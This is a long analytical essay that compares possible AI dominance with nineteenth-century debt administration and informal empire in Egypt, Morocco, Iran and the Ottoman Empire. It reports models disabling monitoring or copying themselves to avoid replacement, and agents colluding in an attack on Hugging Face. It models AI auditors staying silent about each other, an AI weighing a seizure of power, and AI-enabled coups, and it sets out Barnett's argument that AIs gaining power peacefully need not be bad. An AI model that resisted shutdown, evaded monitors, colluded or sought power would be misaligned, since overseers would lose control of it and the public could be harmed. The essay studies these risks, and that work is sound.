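A bounded goal reduces what the AI can gain by seizing power. Suppose an agent wants only to finish this year's refunds and has a 99 per cent chance of doing so. Controlling the whole payment network might raise that chance to 99.9 per cent. But if the attempt carried a 2 per cent risk that engineers would notice and switch the agent off, it would lower the agent's chances.

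Discounting means giving later results less weight than earlier ones. An AI that values each year's results at four-fifths of the previous year's would value a prize of 5,000 in ten years at about 540 now. A long campaign for power would be worth little to it compared with what it could get this year, although a quick campaign might still be worthwhile.

A modest amount of resources may also be enough to satisfy the AI. If each additional unit of computing power means less to it than the last, it may prefer a modest secure supply to a gamble on a huge one. For example, if the AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, it would give up one secure unit for a chance at 100 units only if the chance of success were greater than one in ten. An AI that valued every unit equally would take the gamble if the chance were greater than one in a hundred.

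Even an AI with none of these properties might face other AIs that have different goals and would resist its expansion (*Rivalry among creditors and among AI systems*).

### Contracts and property for AI

Salib and Goldstein, who also helped write the A-corp proposal, argue that humans could live peacefully with misaligned AI if the law allowed the AI to trade. They start with a company that owns a partly misaligned AI and would do better to replace it with one that shares more of its goals. The AI expects to be shut down, so it has reason to attack first. The company expects the AI to resist, so it has reason to shut it down sooner.

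In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein reject several ways of preventing an AI attack. Threats of punishment add little deterrence when the AI already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be switched off is weak protection, because humans could withdraw it as the AI became more capable. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would survive a successful attack to enforce it.

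Courts can enforce small bargains, however. The AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to search for primes. If a trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it would have got from a surprise attack, and the trading can continue. The AI would need rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. With something to lose, it would also have a reason to obey the law. The law could forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight.

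| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Each gets 1,000 | Humans get 5,000, the AI nothing |
| Humans trade | The AI gets 5,000, humans nothing | Each gets more than 5,000 in the long run |

They support this with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involves a party that might one day be able to win while losing almost nothing.

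A problem remains in the table, because trading is worthwhile only if the other side trades too. A side that expects an attack does better to attack, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Legal rights might help by giving each side reason to expect the other to trade, which Salib and Goldstein think may be law's most important role here.

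Their treatment of time is less convincing. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades before cooperation wins. But if each trade counts for d times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d). If d is 0.999, that is 3,000, so no number of trades can reach 5,000. Trade wins only if d is above 0.9994. Partners who trade every day would have to value gains a year away at about four-fifths of today's or more, and partners who trade once a year would have to value next year's gain at 99.94 per cent or more of this year's. So the discounting that would discourage a slow seizure of power would also weaken the AI's reason to keep trading when a quick seizure was possible.

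Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade fails if humans have nothing the AI needs. An AI that wants to find prime numbers but is short of chips might hire people to look after its servers, so it can spend all its computing time on primes. If it is short of energy instead, it competes with people for something they need to live, and would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi notes that Alaska's property is worth about a trillion dollars and that the other 49 American states could change the constitution and take it. He argues that the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear being next and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, whether or not people were useful to them. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could earn wages and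 buy paperclips, and it would revolt only if it expected to get more paperclips that way after allowing for the risk.

Assadi argues that the right to wages would also push companies to solve alignment, because an AI would repay its training costs only if it wanted to. He admits that his scheme depends on many AIs entering the economy gradually. A single AI that quickly outgrew everyone else would not be restrained by the risk of alarming its neighbours. He puts the chance of AI research accelerating explosively through software alone at 5 to 10 per cent.

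In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objected that AIs might cut out whoever produces nothing and feel safe themselves. Assadi replied that today's productive AIs will become obsolete too and would not want that precedent. His answer works if AIs expect newer models to replace them, but it is weaker if they can upgrade themselves indefinitely, which Filan thinks may be easier for software than for people.

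If either proposal works, it lowers the risk of an overt takeover. It does much less to prevent informal empire, because bondholders were also law-abiding owners with enforceable contracts. An AI with the same rights could also lend to governments, and a ban on buying political influence would achieve little unless it covered such loans.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects that human wages may eventually fall too low to live on, but he has argued elsewhere that a peaceful decline in human power need not be bad. Unlike a violent decline, in which AIs kill or rob people, the peaceful one he describes would leave humans with their rights intact and perhaps higher living standards, though they would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth and make fewer of its decisions. He compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, many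 of whom prospered even as they lost their dominance, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

Barnett's moral argument is that the material a mind is made of should not decide whether it may hold power. Parents accept that their children will one day run the world, and he sees no reason to refuse the same to an AI with a comparably sophisticated mind. He expects advanced AIs to have complex goals and probably experiences that matter morally. Nobody can confirm this yet, but the argument is a serious challenge to anyone who treats human control as the only thing worth protecting. Barnett excludes cases where AIs take people's wealth and leave them much poorer, even without violence.

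### Rent, wages and food

Unlike most people, the aristocrats in this comparison owned land. Suppose food for one person costs 1 a year, and a hectare feeds two people when humans farm it. An AI offers 50 a year to cover the hectare with servers and solar panels. The owner could have earned at most 2 by farming, so she accepts and gains at least 48. The AI also gains, because it values the land at more than 50. To keep farming there, the tenant would have to match the AI's offer of 50, but the land produces food worth only 2.

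If AIs want only a few hectares, a tenant they outbid can rent another field. If they bid 50 a hectare for all farmland, growing food must earn that much too. A hectare feeds two people, so food for one then costs 25. A landowner who rents out a hectare can still buy food for two, as much as her land used to grow. A worker who earns 3 a year, which once bought food for three people, can now buy about an eighth of what one person needs.

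She can still find a job. Suppose she maintains servers, which saves the AI computing time worth 4, and the AI pays her 3. Both gain, as they can under comparative advantage, the principle Salib and Goldstein rely on, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the principle does not guarantee that 3 is enough to live on. The blog post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says that in the original theory each country could feed itself if trade stopped, but a person with nothing to fall back on may die. Even the optimistic *AGI will not make labor worthless* says that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough to eat.

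In general, the cost of feeding a person is the rent of a hectare divided by the number of people that hectare feeds. If AI improved farming enough for a hectare to feed 200 people, food would cost 0.25 per person even at a rent of 50, and the worker earning 3 would live well. The outcome depends on whether yields grow faster than rents.

Barnett expects rising land rents to eventually outweigh the gains from better technology, because land is fixed and technology must at some point approach physical limits. In the standard production model he uses, if land accounts for a tenth of income, a thousandfold increase in both workers (human and artificial) and machines halves wages unless better technology doubles output. He guesses a one in three chance that wages will be below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues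 that wages rise in the most straightforward model because people can trade with machines, though it accepts that wages could fall to zero.

Low wages need not mean hunger if people have other income, such as the dividends, welfare payments and charity that Barnett mentions. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes an optimist about wages who expects governments to limit AI's use of energy or tax its owners before people starve. That is plausible if a government can still overrule those owners, but it might be much harder if the government's budget and tax assessments depend on their systems. In the land example, nobody has stolen anything or broken a contract, so the courts would have nothing to correct.

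### Which goals resemble a bondholder's

To behave like a bondholder, an AI would first need a limit on what it wants, low enough for a government to meet from its ordinary income. In the earlier example, quiet control was worth 60 to an AI and a successful seizure was worth 90. An AI that wanted no more than 60 would gain nothing from the extra 30, so it would have no reason to risk a seizure.

A limit on how much an AI seeks would have to apply to all its copies together. If a thousand copies each wanted one data centre, together they would want a thousand, and new versions might want more, much as new loans kept adding to the Ottoman debt. The AI's goal should also have an end point, after which the AI would not mind being switched off.

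Finally, the AI should do worse when the country does worse. Bondholders lost their interest payments if the treasury collapsed, so they had a reason to keep it working. An AI whose goal was to find prime numbers would need the country only until it had its own power supply.

There is little evidence about the goals of present systems. Salib and Goldstein cite tests from 2024 in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 introduced subtle mistakes, tried to disable monitoring or tried to copy themselves elsewhere after being told that systems with different goals would replace them. In some of these tests the researchers had supplied the goal, so the results are better evidence of how a model will defend a goal than of which goals it has. Assadi told Filan that giving property to current models such as Claude 4.5 Opus makes little sense, and that property rights should go to AIs whose desires persist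 across situations.

Engineers could look for open-ended goals by giving agents far more computing power than a task needs and recording what they do with the surplus after finishing. An agent with a limited goal should leave the surplus idle. If agents on many unrelated tasks kept using it for the same purpose, or tried to obtain more, that would be evidence of a persistent and possibly open-ended goal.

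A limited goal does not guarantee limited methods, however. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a narrower aim than bondholders who collect interest for decades. But damaging Hugging Face did them no harm, so their goal gave them no reason to avoid it.

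## Rivalry among creditors and among AI systems

Someone else may still be able to stop an administrator whose demands have no natural limit. France and Russia could obstruct Britain in Egypt fourteen years after the British army had occupied the country, because the international debt commission, the Caisse de la Dette, held money that Britain wanted to spend.

### The Dongola advance of 1896

By 1896 the Caisse had six commissioners, from Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia. Part of Egypt's annual surplus went into a reserve fund of more than £2.5 million, which the Egyptian government could use only with the commissioners' consent. That March, Britain decided to send Egyptian troops up the Nile to retake Dongola, a province of the Sudan. According to Hansard, it asked the Caisse for £500,000 from the reserve.

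1. Four commissioners voted for the advance. The French and Russian commissioners protested that the vote was illegal and walked out, according to Press Association's *The Dongola Expedition*.
2. A syndicate of Paris bondholders sued the Caisse and the Egyptian government in the Mixed Tribunals, the courts that heard cases between Egyptians and foreigners.
3. On 8 June the court ruled against the four commissioners. The Spectator reported that Egypt had already spent £350,000, which it had to refund, and could not touch the other £150,000.
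4. The Caisse lost its appeal, and Egypt had to repay £528,000 including interest.
5. Britain lent Egypt the money at 2¾ per cent.

France and Russia said they were protecting the security for the debt. The Spectator thought their real aim was to embarrass Britain, which was drawing closer to Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. The magazine was not neutral, but the reserve was five times the size of the advance, so the danger to bondholders looks small.

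The obstruction did not stop the campaign. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons in February 1897 that Dongola had fallen at a cost of £733,000. According to Hansard, he admitted that Egypt could offer no formal security for the loan, but noted that Britain was occupying the country and said that having to lend was "rather likely to prolong that occupation". Because France and Russia had kept Britain out of the reserve, Egypt now owed money to Britain, whose army was in Cairo.

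### How France gave up its veto

Lansdowne (1904), in *Despatch to His Majesty's Ambassador at Paris*, listed the powers the Caisse still held. As Foreign Secretary he had an interest in making them look absurd, but they were real. Egypt needed the Caisse's consent for any new loan. The receipts of the railways, the telegraphs and the port of Alexandria went to it through a board of one Englishman, one Frenchman and one Egyptian. Lansdowne quoted Lord Milner's complaint that Egypt had a full treasury but could not spend the money on works that might add a fifth to the country's wealth.

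The Anglo-French agreement of 8 April 1904 ended most of this. France accepted a decree that confined the Caisse to receiving the pledged taxes and paying the interest. Egypt could now borrow without the Caisse's consent and got back £5.5 million that had accumulated since 1890. France also promised not to ask Britain to set a date for leaving Egypt. In return, French bondholders got several years' delay before Egypt could refinance its debt, and Britain promised not to obstruct France in Morocco.

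An example with invented numbers shows why both sides agreed. Suppose a free hand in Egypt was worth 50 to Britain and obstructing France in Morocco was worth 10, while France valued a free hand in Morocco at 50 and obstructing Britain in Egypt at 10. Each would get 10 if both kept obstructing each other and 50 if both stopped. France therefore gained more by trading away its veto in Egypt, which it had used mainly to annoy Britain, than by keeping it.

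Egypt did gain the use of its own savings, though British advisers had the main say in how it spent them. Neither Egypt nor Morocco was a party to the agreement. The UK Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France respecting Egypt and Morocco* (1911) includes a public text in which both governments deny any intention of altering the political status of Egypt or Morocco. It also includes articles, kept secret for seven years, that assigned Spain part of the Moroccan coast once the sultan lost authority there.

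### Morocco's shrinking choice of lenders

According to Hennlichová's study of the British and French contest for Morocco, *Britsko-francouzské soupeření o Maroko (1900–1904) a finanční aspekt intervencionismu*, the regent Ba Ahmad kept the European powers in check until 1900 by manoeuvring between them. After his death the young sultan, Abdelaziz, tried the same with less bargaining power. In 1901 he sent one mission to London and Berlin and another to Paris and St Petersburg. Britain, busy with a war in South Africa, made vague promises, and Germany advised the Moroccans not to provoke the French. The mission to Paris accepted that Morocco would make no political agreement with another power without France's knowledge.

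For a while Morocco could choose among lenders. French banks lent 7.5 million francs in 1902, and British and Spanish lenders followed in 1903. Orient XXI's *When France Used the Public Debt to Colonise Morocco* notes that the large French loan came only in June 1904, two months after France's agreement with Britain. The sultan received 10.5 million of its 62.5 million francs, and the rest repaid earlier loans and covered the cost of issuing the new one. A debt office that answered to the French lenders began collecting customs revenue. The contract also gave the French banks a right of preference, which Le Temps' *La France et Abd el Aziz* (1907) mentions when discussing a later request for money. Morocco's debt office had no outsiders comparable to the Russian and German commissioners of the Egyptian Caisse.

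Germany had no part in the agreement and objected to it. In 1905 the Kaiser stopped at Tangier to declare his support for Moroccan sovereignty. 1914-1918-online's *Moroccan Crises 1905-1911* (2014) describes the international conference that followed at Algeciras in 1906, which affirmed that sovereignty and gave France and Spain control of the police in eight places. Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in July 1911. In a settlement that November, France ceded territory in the Congo, which Omniatlas' *Northern Africa 1912* puts at 275,000 square kilometres, and Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco, which France imposed in March 1912. German opposition had delayed the protectorate until France made concessions, as it had to Britain.

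### What made rivalry useful to a debtor

Ottoman governments had more success. After Britain occupied Egypt, Sultan Abdulhamid II turned to Germany for military advisers and railway builders. In 1910 the French government made a loan conditional on supervision of Ottoman finances. The finance minister, Cavid Bey, refused and borrowed from German and Austrian banks instead. The rivalry also hurt the Ottomans, since any power with a grievance could hold up an increase in customs duties. It was beginning to weaken by 1914, when France and Germany agreed which parts of the empire's railways each would develop.

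Rivalry among creditors gave a debtor room to maneuver when the creditors wanted incompatible things, when each could block the others, and when the debtor could refuse one offer and take another.

| Case | Did the rivals want incompatible things? | Could they block one another? | Could the debtor bargain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, 1881–1914 | Yes, until they began dividing the railways | Often | Yes | A choice of lenders; no occupation over the debt |
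| Egypt, 1896 | Yes | Yes, through the courts | No | Britain paid for its campaign by lending to Egypt |
| Egypt after 1904 | France no longer objected | Hardly | No | Britain had almost a free hand |
| Morocco before 1900 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Independence, though France seized the Tuat oases |
| Morocco, 1904–12 | Only Germany, until 1911 | Partly | Barely | French protectorate |

The table does not show how much of the difference came from these conditions and how much from the debtor's own strength. The Ottoman Empire could bargain partly because it had a large army, while Morocco's treasury was empty and much of the country was in revolt.

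### Four suppliers and one government

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. In its table from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are within five points of one another. The best models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are eight or nine points behind OpenAI's, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A finance ministry therefore has several suppliers to choose from.

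These companies compete for customers and have reason to publicise one another's failures. But the four leaders are all American, and in June 2026 Washington restricted models from two of them within weeks. A foreign government that divided its work among the four would be protected against one company's greed or bankruptcy, but not against an order from Washington. Similarly, a debtor with accounts at four Paris banks would still be exposed to pressure from the French government.

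Open-weight models offer a way out. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry has already downloaded. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings from autumn 2026 of six to seven months in hacking skills and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The blog post *How far behind are open models* argues that the general gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, but concedes that its data are imperfect and that careless hosting of open models may exaggerate the difference.

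A tax agency can tolerate open models that trail the best closed ones by four or even eight months. If the best closed model was good enough to assess taxes last spring, an open model that now roughly matches it is good enough for an emergency. The lag matters more when the agency faces an opponent. Large firms using the newest models to find gaps in the tax code would have an advantage over inspectors working with last year's. The ministry would also have to trust weights that, at present, often come from Chinese companies, and it could not rule out hidden faults in them.

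An alternative helps in bargaining only if the government can switch to it. In the earlier example, an agency that had lost its inspectors stood to lose about 100 in revenue if its provider left, so it would accept a demand that cost 60. Suppose it had paid a second supplier 1 a year to handle a tenth of the files, and that supplier could take over the rest with a shortfall of only 30. The government would then refuse the demand for 60, and the provider could extract at most 30. The second supplier would cost 20 over twenty years, and that spending would look wasteful in any year without a threat.

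Contracts can deliberately make it harder to switch providers, as the French banks' right of preference did in Morocco. An AI provider could do the same with a clause that gives it first refusal on any new system, or by keeping records in a format that only its agents can read. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to let customers take their data to a competitor, but it does not shorten the testing that a new system needs.

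Rival AI companies also lack the French commissioner's power to block. He sat on the Caisse and saw its accounts, and courts would hear his complaints. A company that has lost a tax contract can't see the ministry's files. The ministry would have to create the blocking power itself. It could, for example, give a second company's agents the same files as the first and, when the two systems disagreed about a large refund, hold the refund until an inspector had reviewed it. Like the Caisse, this would sometimes delay payments that should go through, and it would expose taxpayers' records to a second company.

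### Whether a second model would notice

Checking one model with another works best if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random guessing would have produced 33 per cent. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors coincided more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if different companies had built them.

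Suppose the tax agents get 10 assessments in every 100 wrong, and a second model with the same error rate checks them. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would also get about one of those ten wrong. With three equally likely wrong answers, it would match the agents' figure a third of the time, so about one assessment in 300 would be wrong and still pass. If instead it got five of the ten wrong and matched the agents' figure on 60 per cent of those, three wrong assessments in every 100 would pass, nine times as many, though it would still catch the other seven.

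*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) also found that models share mistakes. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with about 90 per cent for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share confident mistakes, but the result was based on only a dozen shared errors and was not statistically significant.

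Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98 per cent of the legal questions. Voting lost correct answers when the majority outvoted the model that gave them. An agency could use those answers by calling an inspector whenever the models disagreed, provided it still had inspectors, but agreement would be a poor reason to skip an inspection.

Shared errors would also weaken a taxpayer's right of appeal. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas almost everyone would have got one if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of that difference is legitimate, because some applicants were unsuitable. But if one company's model wrongly marks a taxpayer as a fraud, a rival company's model reviewing the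 appeal might make the same mistake.

These results all concern mistakes, and multiple-choice tests provide little evidence about whether models from different companies would also come to share unwanted goals.

### When rivals would keep quiet

Two systems with different faults could still protect each other. In simulated markets, AI agents have sometimes kept prices high without any instruction to collude, and researchers have studied whether agents can coordinate without their overseers noticing. The results depend heavily on the task setup, and nobody knows how often such cooperation would arise in an office. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared messages before the attack on Hugging Face are better evidence that agents can cooperate against their instructions, but they all worked for one company on similar tasks.

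Copies of one model should not count as rivals. If a misaligned model runs both the assessments and the audits, the auditing copy shares the assessing copy's goals and has no reason to report it. Copies might act as rivals if each had a goal of its own, such as getting more computing time for itself, but a ministry would be unwise to rely on this.

Different models may also gain more by staying silent about each other. Suppose two misaligned systems each get 60 from quietly steering their share of the work, and each would gain another 20 by exposing the other and taking over some of its files. If an accusation led inspectors to examine both, with an even chance of catching the accuser too, accusing would be worth 40 on average and staying silent 60. An honest system loses nothing from an inspection, so one honest system with access to the files is enough for the check to work, but it is hard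 to know whether there is one.

Competition authorities face a similar problem with price-fixing, and many spare the first firm that confesses. In the example, an amnesty would raise the value of accusing from 40 to 80, so each system would do better to accuse. But the ministry would then have promised to keep a system that it knew, or should suspect, had been steering assessments.

### Competition to be let in

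Rivalry can also make a government dependent sooner. Hennlichová reports that Sultan Abdelaziz of Morocco spent more than 30 million francs on amusements between 1900 and 1903, as much as the state's revenue for those years. Orient XXI adds that the foreign missions at his court encouraged the spending. When France feared that a British loan would turn Morocco into a British protectorate, it backed its own loan, although the sultan had pledged no security. A single cautious lender would probably have offered him less.

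AI companies have similar reasons to establish themselves early. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's use of their models for one dollar, and Google offered its own for 47 cents. An agency can use such offers to compare the systems cheaply. But if it dismisses its inspectors during that year, it will have nobody to do their work when the companies charge full price.

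A ministry can turn down a supplier's discount more easily than it can ignore competition from another state. If a neighbour's AI agents clear cargo in an hour, traders will ask why their own customs office takes two days, and a defence ministry that sees a rival planning faster will push even harder to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both expect this pressure to spread delegation even where nobody wants it. An agreement among the leading companies or states to slow down would relieve the pressure. But the same talks could also settle which company serves which ministry, or which state's models a region must use. Governments outside the agreement would therefore need to see all its terms, including any like the secret articles of 1904.

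## Withholding human cooperation

An outside administrator who has no rival still needs people to do the work, pay the taxes and buy the goods. In the debtor states, administrators depended mostly on the work and consent of local officials, elites, taxpayers and consumers. Even the Ottoman debt administration, which foreigners directed, employed mostly Ottoman Muslims. If enough people stopped cooperating at once, they could undo an arrangement that their own ruler had signed. AI systems that did the work themselves would leave people with much less cooperation to withhold.

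### Robinson's theory of collaboration

Ronald Robinson, who wrote the 1953 article on informal empire with John Gallagher, built a theory around this dependence in his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. He wanted to explain how a few European officials had steered large societies in Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist movements had later persuaded them to leave. His answer to both questions was that Europe sent too few soldiers and clerks to run these countries alone, so its officials relied on the cooperation of local people, which he called collaboration. He argued that European influence lasted only while enough of them cooperated.

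The local partner had to satisfy both the Europeans and his own people. A ruler or merchant got loans, trade, weapons or protection from the Europeans, and in return he opened the country to them or governed it in a way that suited them. He was useful to them only while his people obeyed him, which the Europeans could do little to control. If they asked for too much, he lost his following, and they had to find a new partner, take over themselves or withdraw. Egypt roughly fits this pattern. Khedive Tewfik relied on foreign protection, his army stopped obeying him, and British troops had to keep him on the throne.

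Attard explains that collaboration showed how both formal and informal empire could work. Robinson thought white settlers in Latin America and the British colonies were the ideal collaborators, because they arrived already wanting British trade and capital. Other historians doubted this. John Darwin concluded that British authority over the self-governing dominions, such as Canada and Australia, had to rest on explicit consent.

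In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues concede that the theory may be a truism, though most earlier historians had ignored the point. They also find it too focused on elites, and they include clerks, soldiers, interpreters and teachers. They mostly prefer the word "cooperation", because "collaboration" reminds many Europeans of those who helped the Nazi occupiers. But they warn that "cooperation" can hide exploitation, since colonial states usually turned to violence when cooperation failed.

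In the late nineteenth century, colonial states began to replace chiefs with salaried bureaucracies and so lost touch with their subjects. Bührer and colleagues count this among the main causes of decolonisation. A controller that replaces an intermediary no longer has to bargain with him, but it loses his knowledge of what people will put up with. An AI system might make up for this by watching people more closely than a colonial district officer could.

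Robinson's theory does not predict when refusal will succeed. Two foreign tobacco monopolies, founded within a decade of each other, met very different kinds of refusal.

### Tobacco in Iran and the Ottoman Empire

In March 1890 Naser al-Din Shah of Iran gave a British officer, Major Gerald Talbot, a fifty-year monopoly on buying, selling and exporting Iran's tobacco. Talbot's company would pay the shah £15,000 a year and a quarter of its profits. Growers would have to sell to one foreign buyer, and merchants and shopkeepers would need its permission to trade.

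1. In 1891, as the company's agents arrived, merchants and clerics led protests in Shiraz, Tabriz and other cities.
2. In December a religious ruling appeared in the name of Mirza Hasan Shirazi, the leading Shia cleric of the time. It declared that using tobacco amounted to war against the Hidden Imam, whose return Shia Muslims await. Shirazi lived in Samarra, in Ottoman Iraq, where the shah could not arrest him.
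3. Iranians stopped smoking. By many accounts, even the shah's wives and servants put their pipes away.
4. The shah offered to cancel the monopoly inside Iran but leave the company its exports. The protests went on, and in January 1892 soldiers fired on a crowd at the palace in Tehran, killing several people.
5. The shah cancelled the whole concession that month, and Shirazi lifted the ban.

Iran then had to compensate the company, and the two sides settled on £500,000. The treasury did not have the money, so the government borrowed it at 6 per cent from the British-owned Imperial Bank of Persia and pledged the customs revenue of its Persian Gulf ports. The interest came to £30,000 a year, twice the fixed rent the company would have paid the shah. In 1900 Russia lent Iran 22.5 million roubles on condition that it repay the British loan and borrow from no other foreign power without Russian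 consent. Iranians had ended a foreign monopoly, but compensating the company left their government with foreign creditors and pledged revenues.

The boycott succeeded partly because nobody could replace the smokers. The company could hire other agents or buy from other growers, but it had no other Iranian market. Smokers were giving up a pleasure they could have gone without for months. The shah also had more to lose than the company, because people who obeyed a cleric in Samarra over their own ruler might disobey the shah on other matters.

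In the Ottoman Empire, a company called the Régie leased the tobacco monopoly. Growers who disliked its prices sold to smugglers, and many smokers bought the smuggled tobacco. The government let the company keep its own armed guards, who fought smugglers and villagers for four decades. About 20,000 people died between 1883 and 1925, according to one estimate based on official records and testimony. The figure can only be approximate, but the conflict was clearly far bloodier than the Iranian one. The monopoly lasted until the new Turkish Republic nationalised it in 1925.

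Smuggling reduced the company's sales but gave nobody a reason to settle. The smugglers profited from the difference between what the company paid growers and what it charged smokers, so ending the monopoly would have ended their trade. The bondholders were fairly safe because the company owed the debt administration a fixed rent however much tobacco it sold. In Iran, by contrast, people stopped buying tobacco within the same few weeks, and everyone knew what would make them start again.

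### What a refusal is worth

People's power over an outside controller equals what the controller loses, and cannot replace in time, when they stop working, paying or buying. If a strike costs a company 48 a month and replacing the strikers takes three months, the strike can cost it 144, and the company would do better to refuse any demand that costs more. If replacing them takes only two weeks, the strike can cost it 24. The strikers must also be able to hold out for as long as the company needs them, so people on low wages with no savings often cannot use this power.

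How easily machines can replace people makes an enormous difference. Economists often describe it with a formula of this kind:

Y = (0.5H^r + 0.5M^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, H is human input, M is machine input, and r measures how easily human and machine input can replace each other. When r is close to 1, machines can do almost anything people do. When r is well below zero, each is of little use without the other, like a lorry and its driver.

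In an example where human input H is 1 and machine input M is 10, setting r to −1 makes machines poor substitutes for people, and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. Withdrawing half the human input cuts output to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05), or about 0.95, a loss of 48 per cent. If r is 0.8, machines are better substitutes, and the same withdrawal cuts output from about 5.05 to 4.69, a loss of 7 per cent. The proportional loss is about seven times as large in the first case.

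| Loss of output | Half the people leave, M = 10 | Half the people leave, M = 100 | Everyone leaves, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute (r = −1) | 48% | 50% | 100% |
| Easy to substitute (r = 0.8) | 7% | 1% | 17% |

Adding machines does not always weaken people. In the first row, ten times as many machines leave the strikers slightly stronger, because a strike idles more equipment. In the second row, the extra machines make the strikers almost irrelevant. The number of AI systems a ministry runs is therefore a poor guide to its officials' power, unless we also know which tasks the systems cannot do.

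Nobody has measured r for a whole government. It tends to rise with time, because a ministry that cannot replace its inspectors this week may be able to replace them in a year. The formula also covers only work. When buyers withhold their purchases, the equivalent of a machine is another customer, and when taxpayers withhold their taxes, it is another source of revenue.

### The argument that AI removes this power

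Kulveit and colleagues in effect argue that AI will move the world from the first row to the second. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Consumers earn most of what they spend by working, so both shares would shrink as AI took over jobs. An industry that people refuse to work in because they think it harmful could use AI instead.

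Kulveit and colleagues apply the same logic to the state. Even basic tasks such as collecting taxes depend on most people complying without force. A government cannot mistreat its police and soldiers too badly, or the families and communities they come from, because they might stand aside during an uprising or join it. The paper treats revolt as the last check on a state and expects AI to weaken it. Automated forces would have no family or community ties to the people revolting, and surveillance could let a government break up unrest before it became large enough to threaten it.

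Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse him. With sufficiently advanced AI, a head of state or chief executive could replace them with systems that obey only him. Strikes and civil disobedience after a coup would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. He could eventually dispense with his human allies too.

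In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. Its engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. None of this is illegal, but when an unlawful order arrives, some of the robots carry it out. According to the report, a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening, so the robots would not have to make up the whole army.

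This is control by a human, even though AI makes it possible. Forethought adds that the plotter's AI systems might be secretly misaligned, in which case the coup could succeed for a while before the systems took power from him.

The scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, public administration and hacking. They also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers, which progress on software would not produce by itself. Forethought said in April 2025 that these capabilities were far beyond existing systems, but that AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

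Forethought recommends, among other remedies, that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, bar any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and require systems that follow the law. An AI soldier that refused an unlawful order would partly replace the check that reluctant conscripts once provided. But one software update could change what every copy of the AI is willing to do, while conscripts each decided for themselves. A government would also have to find out whether the AI refused out of respect for the law or in pursuit of some other goal.

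### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He finds that the feedback loops in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, all make the danger worse. He argues that neither paper gives enough weight to people who notice what is happening, organise against it and slow or reverse it. He thinks a society would be unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

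He cites precedents such as the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to spoil training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who won limits on how studios could use AI. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

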